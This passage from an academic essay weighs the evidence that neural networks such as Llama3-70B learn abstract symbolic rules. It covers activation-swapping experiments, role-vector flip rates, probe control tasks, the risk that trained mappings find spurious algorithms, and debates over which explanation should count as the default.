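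### Swapping activations in Llama3-70B

They propose that Llama3-70B solves the problems in three steps, each carried out by a different kind of attention head. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" find the earlier copy of the third item in each complete triple and pass on its position, which shows whether the third item is an A or a B. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt attend to these results and predict that the missing item will be of the same kind. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that fills this role in the unfinished triple.

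To locate the heads, Yang and colleagues copied activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a prompt, from one prompt into another. For example, with syllables and only one complete triple per prompt, the first prompt could be *ga ti ga de ko* and the second *ti ga ga ko de*. The complete triple ends in *ga* in both prompts, and the right answer to both is *de*, but the first prompt follows ABA and the second follows ABB.

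Suppose we replace a head's output at the third item of the first prompt with its output at the same place in the second. If the new output represents only the syllable *ga*, nothing should change. If it represents that the third item is a B, the model should complete *de ko* by the ABB rule and answer *ko*. Since *ko* is not the right answer to either prompt, the model can't have copied the second prompt's answer.

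The effect of the copying is

$$s = \big[f^*(ko) - f^*(de)\big] - \big[f(ko) - f(de)\big]$$

where $f$ is the score that the model gives to each possible next token before the copying and $f^*$ the score afterwards. If *de* leads by 4 points before and by only 1 point after, $s$ is 3, although the model still answers *de*. A positive effect therefore shows that a head influences the answer in the predicted direction, but not that it determines the answer.

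Yang and colleagues averaged this measure over 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly. Relatively few heads had a clear effect, and they were in the expected layers. The researchers identified the retrieval heads with a second design, in which both prompts follow the same rule and only the last two words are swapped.

When the researchers switched off heads of any one of the three kinds, the model lost the correct answer far sooner than in the control, where they switched off less involved heads. This shows that the model needs these heads, but the heads may do more than apply the rule. A model without a rule would also need something like retrieval heads to copy a word into its answer. The symbolic induction heads largely overlap with heads that other researchers found to carry a summary of the current task (the two measures correlate at .82), so switching them off might damage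 many other tasks as well. A better control would switch off heads that are equally important for a different task.

Yang and colleagues also found that the outputs of the first two kinds of head retained some information about the particular words. They conclude that the model only approximates symbol processing, and suggest that this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

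The swaps are better evidence for a rule than the 95% score, because they show that a signal about roles affects the answers. But the study had no negative control, so it doesn't show what the same measurements would look like in a model that solved the problems without the rule.

### Role vectors and the flip rate

Li and Webb found networks that could serve as such a control. They trained 12-layer transformers with the design of the smallest GPT-2 and measured whether each one had a rule signal when it first reached 95% accuracy on new problems.

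For each layer $\ell$, they recorded the activations at the third item of the complete triple, $z^{\ell}$, and averaged them over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. The two averages are the role vectors, $r^{\ell}_{ABA}$ and $r^{\ell}_{ABB}$. Because the tokens are the same, the difference between the averages should reflect the rule and not the tokens. To make the network treat a new ABA prompt as ABB, Li and Webb replaced the activations in every layer as follows:

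$$z^{\ell} \leftarrow z^{\ell} - r^{\ell}_{ABA} + r^{\ell}_{ABB}$$

For ABB prompts they did the opposite. The flip rate is the share of trials in which the altered network gives the answer of the opposite rule:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{\text{opposite}}\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's answer to prompt $i$ after the change, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. For *ga ti ga de ko*, only *ko* counts as a flip. Li and Webb used about 400 test prompts, half of each kind.

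The flip rate needs a baseline too. A network that always repeated the last item would have a flip rate of 50% even if the intervention did nothing, because the last item is the opposite rule's answer to every ABA prompt. In a network that gets 95% of problems right, ordinary mistakes can produce a flip rate of at most 5%.

| Training data | Flip rate at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 vocabulary items, two rules | 0% |
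| 100 items, two rules | 5% |
| 500 to 10,000 items, two rules | close to 100% |
| 100 items, ten rules | 95% |

Ordinary mistakes could account for the 5% for 100 items. All of these networks solved new problems, and their tokens were as arbitrary as the 2025 defence requires, since Li and Webb drew them afresh for each problem and any token could be an A or a B.

The ten rules were patterns of five items, such as ABABA and ABCCC, while the two rules were the usual patterns of three, so the longer examples may account for part of the increase from 5% to 95%. Training a network on only two of the five-item patterns would separate the effect of length from that of having more rules.

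In another experiment, Li and Webb varied the share of tokens that appeared in only one role during training. Accuracy on new problems of the same kind stayed near its ceiling throughout. The flip rate was 98% when every token could fill either role, and fell to nearly 0 when every token had a fixed role. (These networks had five million training problems instead of two million, so their 98% isn't directly comparable with the 5% in the table.)

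With 100 items, the flip rate fell as more tokens had fixed roles, and so did accuracy on problems with reversed roles. This supports the idea that networks with low flip rates relied on the tokens' usual roles.

The flip rates in this experiment are hard to interpret on their own because Li and Webb measured them on the reversed problems. Suppose a network judges the pattern by the usual role of the third item, then picks one of the last two items by its position. It would already give the opposite rule's answer on a reversed problem, so it would count as flipped even if the intervention had no effect. A rate near 0 means that the altered networks gave some other answer, not just that the intervention left them unchanged. Accuracy on the reversed problems is therefore clearer evidence of the shortcut than the flip rate.

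### The same score with and without the signal

When Li and Webb kept training the networks with 50 or 100 items long after their accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply. With 50 items, it rose after about 6.5 times as much training as accuracy had needed. An accuracy test would have given almost the same result before and after the rise.

A smaller network, with two layers and about half a million weights compared with 86 million in the standard one, took longer to reach 95% accuracy on the same task. By then its flip rate was already 96%, whereas the larger network's was 0% at the same accuracy. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the solution that the large one found first.

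These results are the closest thing to a direct test of the necessity premise. The large network with 50 items has the rule signal at the end of its training. If the premise is about a network with the same design and data but a different solution, it appears to be false, because an earlier version of this network passed with a flip rate of 0%. If the premise is instead about the finished network with the rule removed, role vectors can't test it, because they replace one rule signal with another.

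The premise has better support at larger vocabulary sizes. Li and Webb trained three networks at each of six vocabulary sizes from 500 to 10,000, and the flip rates were close to 100% when the networks first passed. If we treat the 18 networks as a random sample of one kind, and all of them had the signal, up to about 15% of passing networks could still lack it (at 95% confidence). For networks like these, a pass is good evidence of the signal, though not proof.

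Attention does not seem to be essential. A network with no attention heads, which received all five items at once, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs with 10,000 items. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, twice as many as the transformer. Li and Webb also altered three features of the transformer that might have helped it handle symbols. The flip rate was still 100% for two of the altered designs and about 90% for the third. Li and Webb took all these measurements at the end of training, so the results don't show whether the signal was there when the networks first passed. It is also unknown how the network without attention carries out the rule.

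### What this means for the 2025 defence

Success on problems made of arbitrary tokens is not enough to infer that a network has learned a rule. The networks with 50 items solved such problems without any rule signal detectable with the role vectors. The defence also depends on the assumption that the training data were diverse enough to make such solutions unlikely.

Llama3-70B plausibly meets that condition, since its vocabulary is far larger than 500 tokens and its training text contains many different patterns. Li and Webb's results therefore weaken the defence as an argument but make its conclusion about Llama more plausible. Other differences make that conclusion less plausible. Llama has about 800 times as many weights as the standard network, and with 50 items, the larger of the two networks first found a solution without the signal. Words in ordinary text also tend to appear in certain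 positions and with certain other words, unlike the tokens in an unbiased training set.

The small networks may not solve the problems as Llama does, either. They developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. They gradually transformed the information about the last two items, in a way that depended on the rule, rather than looking up the missing item through those other heads. Li and Webb say it is unclear how the order of events in their networks would carry over to large models trained on mixed data in several stages.

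Yang and colleagues measured changes in the scores of possible answers, not how often the answer flipped. Applying the role vectors to Llama and counting the flips would give a figure comparable with those for the small networks. Separate counts for common words, rare words and words with a strongly preferred position would be most useful.

### When an intervention misses the rule

A flip rate of 0% means that one particular change, at one position, did not reverse the answers. The network might still have compared the three items somewhere else. For example, a transformer can attend to the whole triple from the end of the prompt. If it compares the items only there, altering its activations at the third item may have little effect, even though it uses the rule.

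Li and Webb, for example, describe the early solution of the networks with 50 items as based on first-order statistics, meaning how often each token fills each role. But in the unbiased data every token was equally likely to be an A or a B, so these statistics could not have predicted the rule, and the networks must have compared items in some way.

One possibility is a list with one entry per token for each pattern, which would need only 100 entries here. If each entry produced its own signal, averaging over all the tokens would leave each signal very weak, so the role vectors would fail to flip the answers. The low flip rate would then be correct evidence against an internalised rule.

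Further interventions could distinguish these possibilities. If role vectors measured at the end of the prompt flipped the answers, the rule was probably present all along. Researchers could also measure separate role vectors for each token. If the vectors for *ga* flipped problems containing *ga* but no others, the network would be using something like the list.

Li and Webb's second task gives another reason for caution, because it shows that a lower flip rate need not mean that the network has found a shortcut to the answer. A prompt such as *Alice friendly Bob tall Bob* requires the answer *tall*, so the network has to link each name with the word after it. When some tokens served only as names and the rest only as descriptions, the flip rate fell from 100% to 44%. But even if *Alice* is always a name, the network still has to link her with the right description.

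High flip rates do not rule out that a network produces its general rule signal from a memorised list of tokens. Li and Webb's other measurements make this less likely for the network they examined most closely. Three heads in an early layer attended from the third item to the matching earlier one, and their outputs were similar for all prompts with the same rule, whatever the tokens.

The size of the intervention matters too. Li and Webb added the difference between the role vectors at every layer. If the change at one layer carries over to the next, the additions accumulate and may push the activations further than any real ABB prompt would. The network might then give the ABB answer in a state it never enters on its own. Copying activations from real prompts reduces this risk, and also revealed an effect at the third item in the same network.

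### Baselines for probes

Researchers often look for a rule signal by training a probe to read some property from a network's activations. But the probe may succeed by learning the property from its training labels, even if the network does not compute it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a baseline for this problem.

Their probes had to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. If *dog* drew "preposition", the probe had to label every *dog* a preposition. A probe can do this only by memorising the label of each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

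$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise nearly any set of labels, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which part of a model looks most informative. With linear probes, ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

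The control doesn't measure only the probe's contribution, because the probe still needs activations that identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that random labels ensure the representation doesn't encode the control task, after a probing method that had looked selective in other tests scored 74% on such a task.

The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to tell which states from a model's written reasoning would help it reach the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognising how early a state came. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled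 ones.

Untrained networks provide a different baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations, then repeated this with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A network with random weights still passes on a lot of information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn which of those words are favourable.

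The test compares the trained network's result with those of $B$ untrained copies:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about .048, so even a small set can reach the usual 5% threshold. If the trained network fails the test, the probe's success is no evidence that training put the information there, though the network may still contain it.

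In a more specific check, Li and Webb trained linear probes on ABA prompts to tell whether the first of the last two items was the right answer, then tested them on ABB prompts, where it never is. A probe that recognised the item's role would always be wrong on the ABB prompts, while one that recognised the answer would always be right. The probes scored 0% in the first five layers, 29% and 73% in the next two, and 100% in the rest. The network therefore seems to represent roles first and work out the answer later. But a probe can't show that the network uses this information, so the interventions are needed.

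### Mappings that find an algorithm in any network

Many interventions use a trained mapping instead of an average like a role vector. Researchers start with a proposed algorithm and look for its variables in the network. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, they keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the mapping until changes to the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. They usually measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of trials in which the network gives the algorithm's answer after they replace the value of one variable with its value from another input.

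Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a flexible enough mapping can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that the network's activations still distinguish all the inputs, and that some set of activations at each layer would produce each possible answer. The mapping can then identify the two inputs from the activations, work out the algorithm's answer itself, and choose activations that make the network give that answer.

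Their experiments went beyond the theorem, since the method also succeeded on networks that couldn't solve the task. In one experiment, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had a variable for the order of the names, much like the choice between ABA and ABB. With a flexible mapping, language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Small untrained networks reached over 80% on the same measure when the task was to decide whether two pairs match.

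Some of these mappings failed stricter tests. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the mapping did not work on the new names. Linear mappings, which can only combine activations by weighted sums, followed the model's real ability more closely during training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too. There is also some evidence that networks represent certain features non-linearly, which a linear mapping could miss. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) still uses only linear mappings, because success with a more flexible mapping is weaker evidence.

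Even a linear mapping can find a variable that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one direction in a language model's activations separates masculine from feminine subjects, and an unrelated direction makes the next verb singular or plural. A mapping can join the two, so that an intervention replacing "the man" with "the woman" appears to change *is* to *are*, even though the model contains no such rule.

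Sutter and colleagues found a similar case in Llama3.1-8b, a smaller relative of Llama3-70B, when they looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, removing the carry should change the answer to 81, and they could make such changes using their mapping. But when they deleted the part of the activations they had located with the mapping, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, down from 99.1%. Deleting random parts of the same size also had almost no effect. They call this strong evidence that the model does not need the deleted part, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for damage.

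Li and Webb's role vectors are less exposed to these problems. Nobody trained them to produce the desired answers, and the test prompts used freshly drawn tokens. Any part of the difference between the vectors that changes the answer is also one in which ABA and ABB prompts differ on average, whereas a parasite feature uses an unrelated direction. The networks with 50 items are also a useful negative control, because they solved the task but the method returned 0%. This shows that the method doesn't find a rule signal in every successful network.

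A genuine match still doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. They also found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone. Across networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping with 100% accuracy.

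Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks and accept that large models may differ, but they think someone would have to show why the problem should disappear. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but more than one remained. They also say that having several explanations may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control a network. It matters more for the claim that a model has internalised a particular rule.

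The role vectors have the same limitation. A flip rate of 100% doesn't show whether a network compares the third item with the first or with the second. The attention heads in Li and Webb's network attended to whichever earlier item matched, which suggests another rule, in which the network finds the match and uses its position. Triples without a match, such as *ga ti wo*, would help distinguish these rules.

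## Whether a non-symbolic explanation can ever be ruled out

Every baseline, control and intervention so far excludes some rule-free methods but not others. Critics can therefore object that the demand for baselines has no end, because a defender of the non-symbolic reading can respond to any result by proposing a richer mechanism that would have produced it without a rule.

In the toy task, a critic could first explain the network's success by a lookup table. If the network completes *ga na ga*, the critic could switch to item statistics. If it then completes *ti ga ti*, the critic could switch to a list with an entry for each syllable, and if it completes *wo fe wo*, to a number-by-number comparison of embeddings.

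Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues, who suggested the last of these mechanisms for T5, admit that tests of inputs and outputs alone currently cannot reliably rule out success through similar embeddings. They see this as a fundamental problem of interpretation, not a technical flaw in earlier studies. Redington and Chater admitted much the same about fragment models.

Defenders of a non-symbolic explanation can't keep retreating if the claim is precise enough. Once their proposed mechanism compares any two embeddings and produces all the answers, the only question left is whether to call it a rule. Davies's test and Hahn and Chater's definition classify it differently, and no baseline could settle which is right. Defenders of rules can also retreat, by finding an excuse for each failure.

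### Quus and the finite controller

A rival explanation also has to fit inside the network. It can't store more than the weights can hold, use patterns that the training data lacked, or take more steps than the network can perform. He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, work out limits of this kind for one type of machine. They start from Kripke's invented operation, quus:

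$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Quus gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has therefore given the same answers as someone who computes quus. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. A short program could compute quus, so it is an alternative to addition, not to rules in general. But a lookup table could also compute it, by storing the 3,249 sums of numbers from 0 to 56 and answering 5 to everything else. Ruling out quus therefore rules out one way of succeeding by memory.

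He and Wu's machine has a trained controller and a hand-designed memory. The memory files a record of each step under the readings of several "clocks", which are counters that run in cycles. The controller can move a clock and retrieve the record from the last time the clock showed its current reading, but it never receives the reading itself. To reverse a string, the controller moves a clock forward one step for each symbol it receives and back one step for each symbol it outputs, whether the string has 2 symbols or 500. By contrast, a network that files each symbol under its position has had no training on position 41 if its training strings had at most 40 symbols.

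Their first theorem covers both designs. If a learner's decisions depend on something that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as position, there is always a possible twin that behaves identically on every training input and differently on some longer one. This escape closes if the decisions depend only on a finite set of situations. A learner is then a table that assigns one action to each situation, so with eight situations and four possible actions there are at most $4^8$, or 65,536, learners. Each incorrect one goes wrong on some shortest input. Let $N(\lambda)$ be the length of that input for table $\lambda$. The longest of these lengths is

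$$N_{\text{teach}} = \max_{\lambda \text{ incorrect}} N(\lambda)$$

Any learner of this kind that is right on every input up to $N_{\text{teach}}$ is right on every input that its memory can hold.

The theorem assumes that the controller has a fixed, finite number of states, and $N_{\text{teach}}$ depends on that number. He and Wu show that if the correct procedure needs $k$ states, a controller with $(m+2)k$ states can follow it while counting the input symbols, then give wrong answers once the count passes $m$. For a two-state procedure, 84 states are enough to answer correctly up to length 40 and fail at 41. Holding a whole string of 40 binary symbols in the controller would take about a trillion states. A limit on the number of states therefore excludes memorisers much sooner than it excludes a quus that works by counting.

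The controller that He and Wu trained doesn't strictly meet the assumption. It has 256 units with continuously varying activity, although noise during training pushed that activity towards a few discrete values. The theorem alone isn't enough to calculate how long its training inputs would have to be to guarantee the rule.

### How much training fixed the rule

He and Wu therefore tested this by experiment. For each task they worked out a threshold, the input length by which every situation a correct procedure has to handle has already occurred. They trained three runs per task on inputs up to various lengths, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. A run counted as extrapolating if it got at least 99% of the output right. The table shows how many of the three runs extrapolated.

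| Task | Threshold | Trained up to 3 symbols | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Duplicating a string | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Operating a stack | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Even-numbered symbols first, then the rest | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Binary addition | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All these runs succeeded at their training lengths. None of the 21 runs with training inputs shorter than the threshold extrapolated, and the best of them scored 71.5%. Reaching the threshold didn't guarantee extrapolation either, since the reversal runs trained on up to three symbols scored between 50.7% and 98.2%. But after He and Wu gave the reversal machines larger clocks, all three trained on up to five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error. A lookup table for binary strings of that length would need $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$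 entries.

Addition was harder to fix. He and Wu gave the trained machines 256 sums of two 100-bit numbers, with these results across three runs:

| Longest training input | Score at lengths 41 to 500 | 100-bit sums exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 symbols | 72.2–83.2% | 0% |
| 20 symbols | 97.5–99.1% | 99.2–100% |
| 40 symbols | 98.9–99.8% | 70.7–100% |

He and Wu describe the first row as a quus produced by training. The machines added correctly at their training lengths but got 37% to 49% of the bits beyond the twentieth wrong, which is close to guessing. Without the memory, they got only 27% to 41% of the output right even at the training lengths, so they weren't just holding short sums in the controller. With twenty symbols, the problem almost disappeared. But the comparison with Kripke's function is loose, because the errors became more frequent from lower to higher bits instead of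 starting at a fixed number. The machines may have had an unreliable version of addition rather than a different rule.

These results limit the rival only in that the theorem rules out a change of behaviour at greater lengths. The rival can still depend on the vocabulary, because the controller's table distinguishes situations by the symbol received and the symbol retrieved, and so can have separate entries for 0 and 1. A table with the instruction "output 0 if the record is 0, and 1 if it is 1" reverses strings of any length, yet it refers to particular symbols.

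The guarantee also doesn't extend to ordinary language models, which usually receive information about position. He and Wu trained transformers on sequences of up to 40 symbols across 15 tasks. Nineteen runs succeeded at the training lengths, but none of them extrapolated to longer sequences. To use the theorem to exclude a quus in a network that receives positional information, one would first have to show that the network's answers don't depend on position.

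### Making the rival predict something

That dependence can be tested without long inputs. In one experiment, He and Wu gave the controller the number of the current step as an extra input. They added up to 460 to this number on inputs of 31 to 40 symbols and counted how many answers changed. For reversal, duplication and the stack task, at most 0.05% of the answers changed, and all nine runs had perfect accuracy at length 500. For modular arithmetic, 33% to 55% of the answers changed, and accuracy at length 500 was between 29% and 67%.

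If a network relies on the step number, changing that number should disrupt its answers. For three tasks it didn't, so this rival explanation was wrong. Its defender could say that the network relies on some other cue to length, but would then need to make a testable prediction about that cue. An unspecified "associative mechanism" doesn't predict either result, because it is compatible with both.

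The same standard applies to rule-based explanations, and He and Wu's account of reversal meets it unusually well. Their clocks repeat after $L$ steps, so on a longer string the machine should retrieve the wrong symbol after its first $L$ answers. On random binary strings of length $n$ a wrong symbol is still correct half the time, which gives an accuracy of

$$A = \frac{L + \frac{1}{2}(n-L)}{n}$$

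With $L = 60$ and $n = 120$, the formula predicts 75%. The measured scores differed from its predictions by an average of 0.27 percentage points, although He and Wu had adjusted nothing to fit the scores.

A rival explanation that can accommodate any result gains little support from each one. Suppose one explanation gives an 80% probability to a score between 74% and 76%, while a vague rival treats every score from 50% to 100% as equally likely and so gives that range only 4%. If these are the only two candidates, a score of 75% favours the first by 20 to 1 and raises confidence in it from 50% to 95%. This does not refute the vague rival, but it removes most of its support. A more specific rival that also gave that range an 80% probability would not have lost support to the first explanation.

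The demand to rule out non-symbolic explanations can be met because it doesn't require proof. Researchers can compare a rule-based explanation with the alternatives that have been specified, and reserve some probability for those nobody has thought of.

### Which reading should be the default

Some researchers would settle the matter by treating one explanation as the default. Comparative psychologists have argued about this approach for more than a century. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan advised them not to explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Following this advice, known as Morgan's canon, many have treated learned associations as the null hypothesis. Redington and Chater gave fragment models the same role in research on rule learning.

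Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, object to this use of "null hypothesis". In one of their cases, chimpanzees prefer to steal food that a competitor can't see. The dominant explanation is that they keep track of what others see. Daniel Povinelli and colleagues proposed instead that chimpanzees only follow rules about observable behaviour, such as "if there is a clear line from an animal's eye to the food, it will defend the food". They called this the null hypothesis because it leaves out the step of inferring a mental state, and held that there was no evidence of mindreading until someone refuted that hypothesis.

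In a well-designed experiment, the null hypothesis is that the factor under study has no effect. Researchers hold other influences constant or spread them randomly over the conditions, then use statistics to estimate how easily chance could have produced the result. Povinelli's hypothesis, by contrast, makes a substantive claim about what causes chimpanzees' behaviour. Bausman and Halina call such a hypothesis a "pseudo-null" and say that researchers should judge it on the same terms as its competitors. They don't claim that it is false.

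The argument applies to some baselines for neural networks but not to others. Marques and colleagues compare one copy of a network trained on a rule with another trained on shuffled answers. This comparison tests the statistical null hypothesis that the difference in training has no effect. A fragment or exemplar model, however, is a rival explanation that needs its own evidence.

Bausman and Halina also mention the opposite abuse, which the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd had described in evolutionary biology. Researchers may call a competing explanation the null hypothesis so that a successful study seems to be one that rejects it. Someone makes a similar mistake if they show that a language model outperforms an n-gram model and conclude that the language model has learned rules.

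Simplicity doesn't establish a default either, because it depends on what one counts. The non-symbolic reading requires fewer kinds of mechanism, since a network needs similarity and memory anyway, but the rule-based reading requires fewer stored items. In the chimpanzee debate, the supposedly simple hypothesis was itself a set of abstract rules. Inconclusive evidence alone therefore doesn't justify accepting either reading of a network's success.

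There can still be practical reasons to require more evidence for one conclusion than for the other. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed much of modern hypothesis testing, compared the choice of which error to avoid to a court's choice between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. The choice depends on the consequences of each error. Someone who plans to use a network on unfamiliar inputs has good reason to act as if it lacks the rule until tests suggest otherwise, but this caution doesn't make the non-symbolic explanation more probable.

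### Rules and similarity on one scale

Tenenbaum argues in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* that rule-like and similarity-based behaviour can come from one process. On this more radical view, the two readings are not really alternatives. Eight people saw examples of numbers that a computer program accepted and judged which other numbers below 100 it would accept. After seeing only 16, they rated most numbers fairly similarly, with slightly higher ratings for numbers like 8 and 17. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected almost everything else. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples.

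Tenenbaum's model considers many possible sets of numbers, such as the even numbers or the numbers from 15 to 24. If the program chooses $n$ examples at random from a set $h$, the probability of the examples $X$ is

$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

provided that they all belong to $h$, where $|h|$ is the size of the set. Smaller sets therefore gain an advantage that grows with every example. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. One example favours the powers of two by about 8 to 1, and four examples favour them by about 4,800 to 1.

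The model then adds up the probabilities of all the sets that contain a new number. The answers are all-or-none and look like the result of a rule when one set has nearly all the probability, but they form a gradient and look like similarity when the probability is spread over many overlapping sets. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's judgements, compared with 74% for a version that used only similarity and 47% for one that always selected the smallest set.

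The model needs a restriction on the concepts it considers to avoid its own version of quus. "Powers of two except 32" is a smaller set than "powers of two", so it makes the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 about twice as probable. Tenenbaum avoids this problem by including only sets that people would find plausible. As with He and Wu's controller, a restriction on the learner is part of what excludes the odd alternative.

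If Tenenbaum is right, neither sharp nor gradual answers are evidence about whether a separate rule mechanism exists. His account changes which behaviour distinguishes the readings, but comparison models are still needed. His own study used two versions of the model, each with only one kind of process, as baselines, and the full model's success would have shown much less without them. He also allows that the brain may approximate the full calculation with separate circuits for rules and similarity. The brain could then use different procedures for the two, even if a single theory describes the problem they solve.

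### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths and colleagues make a similar division using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. Marr's example was bird flight, which one can explain by aerodynamics or by feathers and muscles. For a mind, the computational level concerns the problem and its ideal solution, and the algorithmic level concerns the processes and representations that approximate this solution. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbolic systems belong mainly to the computational level and neural networks to the algorithmic level.

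On this view, a grammar can explain much of what a language model does even if the model doesn't contain the grammar, because the model learned to approximate text that follows it. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Such novelty once counted as evidence for symbols in the mind, but Griffiths and colleagues now also want evidence from error patterns, response times and the inner workings of networks.

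This proposal reduces the need for non-symbolic baselines, but only for the weaker claim that a network approximates the ABA rule. Showing this requires testing the network's answers on a wide range of triples, regardless of how it produces them. The claim that it has internalised the rule is about the algorithmic level, where all the rival explanations are still possible. Griffiths and colleagues also say that training on data from symbolic systems, such as language and computer code, seems critical to these abilities. That claim needs its own control, and they leave open whether networks could acquire the abilities in another way.

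*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) places symbols inside the networks too, but only approximately. It reports that the internal states of many models fit a format called a tensor product representation, after a linear transformation. This format combines a list of numbers for each item with a list for its role, and adds up the results. For *ga ti ga*, the sum would be

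$$ga \otimes r_1 + ti \otimes r_2 + ga \otimes r_3$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ stand for the three positions and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. The study concludes that symbols are central to how networks work, although networks don't implement symbol systems exactly.

If so, whether the network uses symbols has no yes-or-no answer, and one should ask how closely it approximates a symbolic system. A measure of closeness needs baselines even more than a yes-or-no claim does, because a moderate fit is hard to interpret without knowing how well an untrained network would fit. The format also records only which syllable is in which position, so a network could represent *ga ti ga* this way without using the match between the first and third syllables.

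### The network together with its text

The remaining proposal, from Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues, is to count the text a transformer reads and writes as part of the system, where it can serve as memory. When T5 copies a string, it has to attend to the right position and then reproduce the token there. The first step resembles a computer reading a memory address, which doesn't depend on what is stored there. In the detection tasks, T5 can't go back to the input between steps of output, so it has to do all the computation internally. That would explain why swapped letters caused it much less trouble in copying and reversing than in detection.

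They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. One could train T5 to write the reversed string before it decides whether the original is a palindrome. If the lack of external memory was the problem, T5 should do much better with swapped letters. The explanation would lose support if T5 wrote the reversed string correctly and still judged by which letters appeared. Li and Webb's network without attention also suggests that a network can develop a rule signal without this kind of memory access, at least for triples.

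Even if the proposal is right, it doesn't show that the combined system has a rule independent of its inputs. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues say that T5 learns to reproduce each token separately, so part of the process resembles "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*". An n-gram program that reads the last few words and writes the next one also has a processor and an external memory, but it only looks up stored counts.

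If the claim is about a language model together with its written working, the rule-free baseline must also be able to write and reread its own working. A baseline that has to answer in one step might fail because it lacks memory, in which case its failure would not be evidence that the task needs a rule.
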